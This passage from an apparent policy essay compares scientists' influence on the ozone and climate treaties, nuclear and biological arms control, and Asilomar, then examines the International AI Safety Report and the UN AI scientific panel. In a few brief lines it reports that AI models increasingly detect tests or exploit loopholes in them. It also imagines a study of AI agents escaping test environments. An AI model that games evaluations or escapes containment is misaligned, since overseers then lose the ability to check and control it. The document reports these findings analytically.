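Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in recent years. Emissions might have grown faster without the treaties, but they are far from the rapid decline that the Paris temperature goals require.

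### Why agreement on the cause was not enough

Climate scientists agree that people are causing the warming, but they agree less about how bad it will get. A basic measure is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2013 the IPCC's likely range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and Grundmann notes that the problem could be anything from minimal to catastrophic depending on the true value. But this uncertainty can't be the main obstacle to binding limits, because governments did not respond with such limits when the IPCC narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 °C in 2021.

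Choosing a remedy for climate change is a bigger difficulty. Once governments accepted that CFCs destroyed ozone, the obvious response was to stop making them. For climate change, Grundmann lists twelve proposals, including nuclear power, carbon taxes, vegetarian diets and abolishing capitalism. Some of them contradict each other, and climate science can't determine which is best. He calls ozone a "tame" problem, with a clear solution, and climate a "wicked" one, which societies can manage but never finally solve.

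These labels describe the difference well but explain less of it than they seem to. If companies had found a cheap replacement for coal and oil in 1990, climate change would probably have looked like a much tamer problem. Energy, transport, farming and housing all produce greenhouse gases, so cutting emissions threatened far more businesses and jobs than cutting CFCs did.

The American estimates for Kyoto show how a senator could accept the science of climate change and still reject the treaty. They were based on an influential economic study by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, which put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion. But the study found that Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100, because the treaty put no limits on developing countries and required only small cuts from the rest.

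Other estimates of Kyoto's cost varied so much that politicians could easily find one to support a position they already held. An early analysis by the Clinton administration implied that the average American family would pay $70 to $110 more a year for energy by 2010. An industry-funded study put the average cost at $2,700 per household.

The Senate's votes fit Sunstein's explanation. In 1987 it voted 80 to 2 for strong action on ozone. Ten years later, before the Kyoto meeting, it voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Europe moved in the opposite direction, from resisting limits on CFCs to favouring limits on greenhouse gases. The two sides expected different costs and benefits from the two agreements, and it is hard to explain the reversal by saying that only one of them respects science.

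Ozone depletion and climate change also differed in who bore the costs of acting and who benefited. With ozone, rich countries expected to gain so much that they could afford to pay poorer ones to cooperate. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor, so they can't pay the rich emitters to stop.

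Fossil fuel companies spread doubt about climate science, which probably helped them prevent action, but this doesn't fully explain why the ozone and climate outcomes differed. The CFC industry had also campaigned aggressively in the 1970s, and a DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". DuPont changed its position when it had less to lose and new products to sell. Oil companies had no equally attractive alternative, so they had more reason to keep fighting.

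The Kigali Amendment helps separate these explanations. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. A timeline by Bass Connections records that governments agreed in 2016 to reduce HFCs by amending the Montreal Protocol. The main reason to limit HFCs was climate change, and the science came from the same field whose findings had not led to binding limits on carbon dioxide. But HFCs have a limited range of uses, companies had developed substitutes, and the ozone treaty already had a fund and trade rules. This suggests that the wider climate treaties were held back mainly by the cost and difficulty of the remedy, not by a lack of trust in climate scientists.

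The consensus on climate did put the subject on the political agenda and give governments a shared account of the problem to negotiate from. Almost all of them joined the 1992 Convention, which committed them to gather and share information about their emissions. They also agreed on temperature goals that anyone can use to judge their pledges. This is real cooperation, but it is much easier for governments than giving up fossil fuels.

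### What the two cases show

The five conditions from the theory of expert influence help to show where ozone and climate differed:

| Condition | Ozone in 1987 | Climate since the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on cause and remedy | Broad agreement on the long-term danger, dispute about the hole, and a clear remedy | Near-unanimity on the cause, but no agreed remedy |
| Access to officials on both sides | Good in Washington, weaker in Europe | Very good, through the IPCC |
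| Bearable cost | Yes, because substitutes were coming | Only for small or voluntary cuts |
| Verification | Fairly easy, with few producers | Possible for most fossil fuel use, harder for farming and forests |
| An event that opened the way | The Antarctic hole | Many disasters, but no comparable shock |

Climate scientists had better access to governments than ozone scientists did, and they eventually agreed more firmly on the cause of the problem. But these advantages didn't outweigh the expense of the remedy. This is strong evidence that scientific consensus isn't sufficient for strict limits, even when governments formally endorse it.

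Verification mattered less for these agreements than it would for strict limits on AI. This is because, as with the Mediterranean plan, a country that complied while others cheated did not become vulnerable to the cheaters. Scientists can also detect some cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. The climate treaties failed to produce deep cuts mainly because governments had not promised deep cuts, rather than because countries cheated in secret.

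The ozone hole was probably important too, because it was sudden, visible and easy to picture. However, DuPont's change of position and the most detailed scientific review both came in 1986, within about a year of the hole's discovery, so it is hard to know how much effect the hole would have had without them.

The ozone agreement shows that governments can cooperate without full scientific consensus. In 1987 they accepted a 50 per cent cut in CFCs while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. But agreement among scientists did matter. They broadly agreed by then that CFCs could destroy ozone and that continued growth in their use was dangerous, so governments had a well-supported theory and a remedy that followed from it, though not final proof.

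The climate case is enough to disprove the claim that scientific consensus always leads to strict limits. But ozone and climate differed in cost, remedy, number of polluters, distribution of harm and much else, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. Sunstein warns against drawing general conclusions from "only two data points". The HFC agreement adds a third, but it isn't independent, because governments built it on the ozone treaty.

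Regulation can also lower the cost of complying. CFC substitutes were cheaper than expected, partly because regulation created a market for them. An early, modest limit on something that looks expensive to give up might therefore make stricter limits affordable later. It might also achieve little, as Kyoto did, and nobody can tell in advance which will happen.

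## Scientists in nuclear and biological arms control

Arms control is a much closer precedent than the CFC phase-out for experts' influence on AI policy, because a country that gives up a weapon while its rival secretly keeps it could lose a war, whereas a country that gave up CFCs while others cheated lost some money. Many arms control scientists also worked for the governments they were trying to persuade, and secrecy laws limited what they could tell anyone else.

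### The first warnings about the atomic bomb

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists at a Chicago laboratory of the American bomb programme sent their government a secret warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. The scientists expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb just over four years later, in August 1949.

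The seven opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, because they thought this would destroy the trust that an international agreement required. They suggested first demonstrating it on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. Even if no agreement was possible, they argued against early use because it would start the arms race sooner and shorten America's lead.

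Their forecast was good, but there is no sign that it changed the decision. The committee that advised President Truman on the bomb reconsidered the matter that month and kept its earlier view. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the committee's scientific panel as the link between the scientists and the policymakers. That panel, which included Robert Oppenheimer, reported that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials therefore heard conflicting advice, and the scientists with the best access to them disagreed with Franck.

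Franck and colleagues also wrote that "no paper agreement can be sufficient", because no nation could stake its existence on trust in other nations' signatures. They proposed either rationing uranium ore, with resident inspectors to control how much each country mined, or keeping track of every pound of uranium. Rationing would have been simpler but would also have ruled out nuclear power.

In 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer worked out a more ambitious scheme, in which an international authority would own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons first. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes how this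 dispute over what should come first blocked agreement until 1957.

In the autumn of 1946, the experts advising the UN's atomic energy commission, including the Soviet ones, agreed that they had found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. But under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed all its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. So each government could reject the other's plan even if it sincerely feared nuclear war.

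### From Pugwash to the Conference of Experts

Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957. Two of them, Eugene Rabinowitch and Leo Szilard, had served on Franck's committee. The meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences, whose participants attended as individuals rather than as government representatives, a format now called Track II dialogue.

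One of its subjects was the radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. Fallout from an American test in 1954 had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man had died. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) calls fallout the first rationale for a test ban. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous it was. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer if testing continued, while the physicist Edward Teller thought smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did.

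In September 1957, the United States exploded a bomb so deep underground that no radioactive material escaped. This test, called Rainier, showed that a country could keep testing without producing fallout. It also showed that a complete ban would be harder to verify, because other countries could detect such an explosion only by the shaking of the ground.

President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political question, but agreed after Eisenhower called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. Richards and Zavales report that the Soviets took this phrase to mean a treaty would follow the talks, whereas the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a very senior diplomat, while the US State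 Department sent only three fairly junior observers.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four communist countries. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect nuclear tests in the air and the sea. Both kinds of test give off sound waves, and tests in the air also give off radio signals and radioactive debris. Agreeing on underground tests was much harder, because the experts had measurements from only one, Rainier, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons of TNT.

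The experts had one accepted method of distinguishing explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the ground should first move down at some stations. But the first movement is small and easily lost in background noise, especially if the explosion is weak. A network would need more stations to detect weaker explosions.

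The Soviet delegation suggested 100 to 110 monitoring posts. American physicists calculated that about 650 posts would be needed to identify 90 per cent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The British proposed a compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which they thought could identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on the British plan.

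That left between 20 and 100 suspicious earthquakes a year that would need on-site inspection. The experts couldn't agree on who would order the inspections. The Western side wanted every unidentified event to trigger an inspection automatically, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

Eisenhower said that the experts' agreement "opens up a prospect of progress" in disarmament, and he offered to negotiate a treaty based on their report. Formal talks began that October. Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, hoped that scientists would find a common language once an international problem was put in scientific terms.

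### How the experts' agreement came apart

The United States tested more bombs underground in October 1958, and its seismologists concluded that such explosions produced weaker signals than the Rainier data had suggested. Weaker signals resemble those of smaller earthquakes, which are far more common. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion, rather than the 20 to 100 estimated earlier.

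Soon afterwards Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, described a way to hide a nuclear test. If a country exploded a bomb inside a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed, and the seismic signal might be up to 300 times weaker. A government panel thought a factor of ten more likely, but even that could make a violation much harder to detect.

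When the experts met again in Geneva in late 1959, they disagreed about almost everything. Barth, who used the verbatim records, reproduces the formulas that the two sides fitted to the American tests. *M* is the magnitude of the shaking, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas give nearly the same result for a 20-kiloton bomb, 4.95 and 5.07, but for a one-kiloton bomb they give 3.65 and 4.2. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. The dispute was therefore mostly about small explosions, which were also the easiest for a cheating country to hide.

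Both sides had reasonable arguments. The Soviet scientists left out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, because a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves that arrive there. This effect is real, but leaving out low readings also raised the average, which suited their government. The Americans insisted on using all the data. The Soviets also rejected the American seismographs because they didn't exactly match the instruments specified in 1958. The Americans replied that no existing instrument did.

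Barth found that every scientist's position at the talks matched his nationality. The American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban, but they all thought the new data mattered. Hans Bethe, one of the best-known supporters of a ban, joined Latter in defending the theory that a cavity could hide a test. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets eventually conceded that the theory was valid on paper.

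Barth found nothing in the records to show that the Soviet scientists didn't believe their own arguments, and the American scientists' instructions didn't tell them to stress disagreement. With so little data, honest scientists could choose different methods, and their governments' positions probably influenced which ones seemed reasonable. A joint panel can therefore divide along national lines even if all its members are honest.

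According to a 1981 formula, a one-kiloton explosion at the American test site in Nevada produces a seismic magnitude of about 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two estimates. At the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan the figure is about 4.45, so small Soviet tests would have been easier to detect than even the Soviets had claimed. These comparisons are approximate because methods of measuring magnitude have changed since 1959. Romney had expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the real number was about zero.

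The governments still nearly agreed. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning all tests in the atmosphere and under water, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviets accepted the threshold but not the number of inspections, and asked for a moratorium on smaller tests. American experts thought magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 20 kilotons, but it later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 in Kazakhstan. The treaty would therefore have limited Soviet underground tests to about a quarter of the yield allowed for American ones, which neither government intended.

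### The treaty that left out underground tests

More sensitive instruments made verification harder in one way, because they detected more seismic events that somebody would have to identify or inspect. In March 1962, the Department of State (1962) recorded the joint conclusion of American and British experts that existing Western instruments could detect about 125 shallow seismic events a year in the Soviet Union, while the network planned in Geneva would detect about 1,000.

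That year, Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested sealed automatic stations that could reduce the need for inspectors. In December, Khrushchev offered to allow three such stations and two or three inspections a year. By early 1963, the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections, but neither side would compromise further.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to reach an agreement, and in August 1963 they settled for a partial ban on nuclear tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty still allowed underground tests but prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations with its own instruments and without entering the other's territory.

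The treaty dealt with the fallout that had alarmed the public, but did little to slow weapons development. The nuclear powers conducted more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. Moving the tests underground may also have weakened public pressure for a complete ban, since people no longer had to worry about fallout.

Richards and Zavales think the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. By the late 1960s, they argue, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network, which would have made monitoring about ten times better. Monitoring improved partly because the dispute led the American government to increase its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold.

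Governments did not agree on a complete test ban until 1996, almost thirty years after monitoring had, by this account, met the technical standard, and the ban has still not entered into force. The US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission had opposed a ban from the start, and doubts about detection gave them a respectable argument against it. Verification explains the scope of the 1963 treaty better than it explains the long delay in extending it.

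### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify a ban. In 1986 a private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. American scientists had instruments running in Kazakhstan by July.

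Stations this close to a test site receive strong seismic waves, before they reach the zone where the Earth weakens them. The project was probably more important politically, because Soviet officials had for decades treated foreign monitoring on their soil as a cover for spying. In a few months, two private institutions showed that such monitoring was possible, which their governments had been arguing about since the 1950s.

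The project didn't verify a test ban, though. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans turn off their instruments during the explosions. The stations could measure how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock and how much background noise there was, which would help in designing a real monitoring system.

Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, counts the acceptance of intrusive inspections among the successes and partial successes of the international movement of scientists and activists. The Soviet Union accepted extensive inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that it signed in December 1987. But nobody had managed anything similar under Khrushchev, and Gorbachev already wanted better relations with the West, so the seismologists were working with a government that had its own reasons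 to open up.

### Whether scientists changed Soviet minds about missile defence

The strongest claims for Pugwash's influence concern missile defence. American physicists argued that a system for shooting down incoming missiles would be both useless and dangerous, although it sounds harmless because it is meant to protect people. They reasoned that an attacker could fool it cheaply, for instance with decoys, and that the other side would build more missiles to be sure of getting through.

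Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* reports that American scientists made this argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty. It says that two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government. If so, it took several years, since the Soviet premier was still saying in public in 1967 that defensive systems saved lives and didn't cause the arms race. His government agreed to talks in 1968, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country only two defended sites.

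Some of the evidence comes from the Soviet side. Evangelista cites a September 1972 draft memorandum on the first 15 years of Pugwash, found in Millionshchikov's papers. It credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the 1963 test ban and the ABM Treaty. *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, in Physics Today, recalls that in the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists wrote to American colleagues that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists about missile defence.

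These sources agree, but they are not very independent. Millionshchikov led the Soviet Pugwash group and was reporting on its achievements to the academy that supported it. According to the letter, Americans had persuaded Soviet physicists, but this does not show that the Politburo was persuaded. A record of Soviet leaders changing their position after hearing the physicists' argument would be much stronger evidence.

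The scientists' access to government is easier to show. Adler argues that American experts developed the theory of arms control at home, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. According to Evangelista, a seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960 brought scientists together with strategists such as Thomas Schelling, Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy. Bundy became national security adviser in 1961, and Kissinger held the same post when the United States negotiated the ABM Treaty. Some of the American experts could therefore make their case from inside the government.

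Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access. Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, valued Pugwash because participants could unofficially inform the bodies that handled negotiations. Evangelista (1995) argues in *The paradox of state strength* that the loosening of the Soviet system after 1989 made it easier for disarmament advocates to promote their ideas but harder to get them adopted. A closed government may listen to very few outsiders, but an outsider who reaches its leaders has fewer other institutions to win over.

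Sceptics can explain the ABM Treaty without giving the scientists much credit. Evangelista himself lists other causes, including rough equality between the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and a fear of nuclear war that came from memories of the Second World War. The Soviet Union also had a simple strategic reason to limit missile defences. It may have expected to lose a race against American technology. Within days of a US Senate vote to fund an American system, it announced that it was ready for talks.

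*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded without a consensus about its purpose, because people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side could all support it. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, argues that the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons appeared to reconcile American and Soviet ideas of stability but actually reflected the American view. If a treaty could give a false impression of agreement in 1991, the wording of the 1972 ABM Treaty isn't good evidence that Soviet leaders had accepted the physicists' theory.

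Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain more broadly that research on the end of the Cold War has neglected material explanations. They count dozens of complex accounts of the influence of ideas, and cite Evangelista's book among such work, but only a few basic accounts of the Soviet Union's economic and other material incentives. Scholars have therefore tested the main alternative explanation less thoroughly, though this doesn't show that the scientists were unimportant.

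A later episode shows how much scientists' influence depended on their audience. In April 1985 Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists told people in Moscow that they shouldn't wait for legal limits on Reagan's missile defence programme, known as "Star Wars". He argued that Americans would lose interest in the programme if both sides reduced their missiles. Gorbachev kept insisting on limits first. In early 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, argued in public that the programme would never be militarily significant and that Gorbachev should go ahead with reductions. Physics Today reports that the Soviet leadership endorsed this view two weeks later.

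Two weeks is impressively fast, but the idea was not new to Moscow, and Gorbachev had other reasons to want a deal. Sakharov may have supplied a convincing argument at the right time, or his fame may have helped justify a decision that was already close. Drawing on archives and interviews, Evangelista's *Unarmed forces* concludes that such outsiders were crucial "at times" because they supplied information and ideas that favoured moderate policies over hard-line ones. That seems about right for 1972 as well. The physicists' influence probably helps explain why both governments chose to limit missile defences, but not so much why they wanted an agreement.

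Evangelista is cautious about applying this history to China. Contacts between Soviet and American scientists were special because they were rare, and Chinese and American scientists have many more of them. He also asks whether scientists have privileged access to China's leaders, and whether those leaders could act on scientific advice if the security establishment opposed it.

### Biologists at Asilomar and in the Soviet Union

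Millionshchikov's list also includes the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons. It was easy for the United States to accept, since President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. He did so partly because nuclear weapons made germ weapons seem unnecessary. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had encouraged the decision by sending papers to Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard. Meselson argued that the United States gained nothing from developing cheap weapons of mass destruction that poorer enemies could copy.

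The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

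Scientists helped start this expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy, persuaded the leadership that new genetic engineering methods could produce better weapons. He had the same rank and kind of access as Millionshchikov, which shows that privileged access also helps scientists who want to build weapons.

Biologists elsewhere were discussing the dangers of the same methods. In 1974 American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria with added cancer genes might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists and including some from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could continue.

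They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones required sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Scientists were to put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded. It later relaxed the rules as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

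At Asilomar, scientists restricted their own research before anybody had been hurt, and while they still disagreed about how large the danger was. But they asked little of each other. A researcher who followed the rules lost some time and money, and one who broke them risked losing a grant. Most worked in open laboratories and wanted to publish, so colleagues could often see what they were doing. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. The rules covered accidents by people who wanted to avoid them, but not a government deliberately developing dangerous organisms in secret.

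The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the Asilomar meeting, and the Soviet Union was already breaking it by then. The treaty did not provide for inspections, which may have encouraged suspicion as well as cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist at Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their former sites in 1991.

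### The five conditions in these cases

| Case | Cause and remedy | Access to officials | Cost | Verification | Opening event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control, 1946 | Danger clear, order of steps disputed | Good in the US, unclear in the Soviet Union | Very high | Not yet in place | Hiroshima |
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Fallout harmful, though experts disputed how much | Very good on both sides | Low, as tests could move underground | Good from outside | Cuban missile crisis |
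| Limits on missile defence, 1972 | Growing agreement | Good on both sides | Moderate, as the defences were unreliable | Good, by satellite | No single event |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Broad agreement in the West, secret dissent in the Soviet Union | Good on both sides | Low for the US, higher for the Soviet Union | None | Nixon's decision of 1969 |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Risk uncertain, precautions agreed | Good in the US | Low | Mostly open research | A new technique |

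Scientists had good access to officials in nearly every case, so access can't explain why some agreements worked better than others. Better explanations are how much an agreement required countries to give up and whether they could check each other's compliance. The superpowers accepted limits in 1963 and 1972 that they could check without entering each other's territory, while the Soviet Union had little to lose by accepting a ban on biological weapons that nobody could check.

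Verification didn't always prevent cheating, but it affected whether violations were confirmed and corrected. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that broke the ABM Treaty. The United States complained for years, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Western governments also suspected that the Sverdlovsk outbreak came from a weapons site, but they had no right to inspect it. Meselson, who had helped to end the American programme, found the Soviet explanation of contaminated meat plausible for much of the 1980s. He changed his mind after he was able to investigate there in 1992.

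## International scientific assessments of AI

Two groups of experts from many countries now regularly assess the scientific evidence on AI for governments. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which began at a summit in Britain in 2023. The other is a United Nations panel of 40 experts that started work in 2026. By contrast, the experts who met in Geneva in 1958 wrote only one report on detecting nuclear tests, and new data undermined it within months.

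An assessment that American and Chinese officials both trusted could show each government what the other's advisers believe, which surveys and open letters can't do.

### Three qualities that compete

People who study assessments usually judge them by three qualities. An assessment is credible if other scientists think it gets the evidence right. It is relevant if it answers questions that officials face, early enough to affect what they do. It is legitimate if the governments concerned think the process treated them and their worries fairly.

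An assessment can have one of these qualities without the others. If American engineers wrote a flawless study of how AI agents escape from test environments, Chinese officials might accept every measurement but still refuse to use the study as a basis for negotiation, because nobody from China helped decide what to study.

Improving one quality of an international AI assessment often makes another worse. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which drew on a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford University's AI governance initiative, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out that governments are more likely to accept findings they helped to write, but that writing with governments is slow and can weaken the findings. The IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line, typically takes five to seven years to produce a report.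 Relying on peer-reviewed research makes an assessment more credible, but much of the newest work on AI appears outside journals, and companies keep some of the best data to themselves.

Even the choice of an assessment's subject is political. A report on the dangers of the most advanced systems may frustrate countries that mainly fear missing out on the technology, but a report on all of AI takes longer and gives its authors more to disagree about.

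### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in Delhi.

Scientists write the International AI Safety Report, and governments advise them. A team of just over 30 people, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, has full discretion over the text. Specialists check early drafts. The team then sends a full draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations, and an advisory panel nominated by countries and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal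 institute that Bengio founded, and foreign officials could easily see the British role as a sign of British influence.

Because nobody has a veto, the writers don't need wording that every nominee can accept, but a nominee who disagrees can do little about it. Pouget and colleagues note that Ireland's representative added a brief dissent to the interim report, complaining that its general tone was "excessively negative".

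The contributors to the 2026 edition hold very different views. Sayash Kapoor helped to write it and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, although both regard AI as a normal technology. Other senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are far more worried, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Where the contributors disagree, Bengio and colleagues describe the range of opinion. For example, they write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Presenting the range is honest, but it lets a minister choose whichever scenario suits an existing policy.

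The 2026 edition is firmer about what has already happened. It reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. AI abilities were still uneven, and a system that answered expert-level science questions could fail to count the objects in a picture. Testing before release had become less reliable because models more often detected tests or exploited loopholes in them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, though most such measures remained voluntary.

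Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the scope from the 2025 edition, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, to concentrate in the 2026 edition on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They wanted to complement the UN panel, which would deal with the broader questions.

### Who backed the 2026 edition

The published list of nominating bodies includes 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the UN. China, India and Britain are on it, but the United States is not. Bengio confirmed that the American government, which backed the previous edition, had declined to back this one. The advisory panel for the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), an interim report published in November 2025, still had members from 30 countries. A late American withdrawal could explain the drop from 30 to 29, but the drop doesn't prove there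 was one.

Backing the report commits a government to very little. Nominees give only technical feedback, and the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. So the list of backers, which includes China but not America, doesn't show whether either country's leaders accept the findings.

The report still drew on American expertise. Several authors work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft. But it probably lost a person in or close to the American government with a reason to read the drafts and explain them to colleagues. In the ozone and arms control cases, that kind of access was one of the main ways experts influenced policy.

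### The UN panel and the vote against it

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list of members.

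In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list of 40 members for a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States, which had requested the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members didn't vote. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

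The American government argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. Ukraine had a narrower objection to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. Neither country was disputing the panel's findings, since it hadn't published any. The vote is therefore evidence of the American government's view of the UN, but hardly of its view of AI risk.

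The panel is more representative than most groups of AI experts. Eight of its 40 members come from African countries, a far larger share than in the Delphi study of AI risks. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. Members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government.

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that the contents represent "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. This rule prevents a single member from blocking a finding, but it also means readers can't tell whether 39 members or 25 supported a particular sentence.

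### From first meeting to Geneva in four months

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after three days of meetings in person and more than 60 meetings online. Parts of the report are visibly rushed. According to the summary, over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, compared with 1940. This mistake does little harm, but more like it would help a government that wanted to dismiss the report.

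The panel's *Preliminary Report* was due in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where it was to be the common scientific starting point. Delegates had five days to read it. The panel's web page has the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French, so delegates who needed Chinese, Arabic, Russian or Spanish could read the conclusions but not most of the evidence.

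The UN panel's scientists didn't need anyone's approval in Geneva because they had already published their report on their own authority. Governments could discuss, praise or ignore it. The panel gained speed and independence but gave up the IPCC's advantage, which is that governments can't easily dismiss findings they have approved.

At the launch, Secretary-General Guterres said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The panel's scientists could not make that call to act, because the panel must be relevant to policy without recommending any particular policy.

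### Loss of control, misuse and inequality

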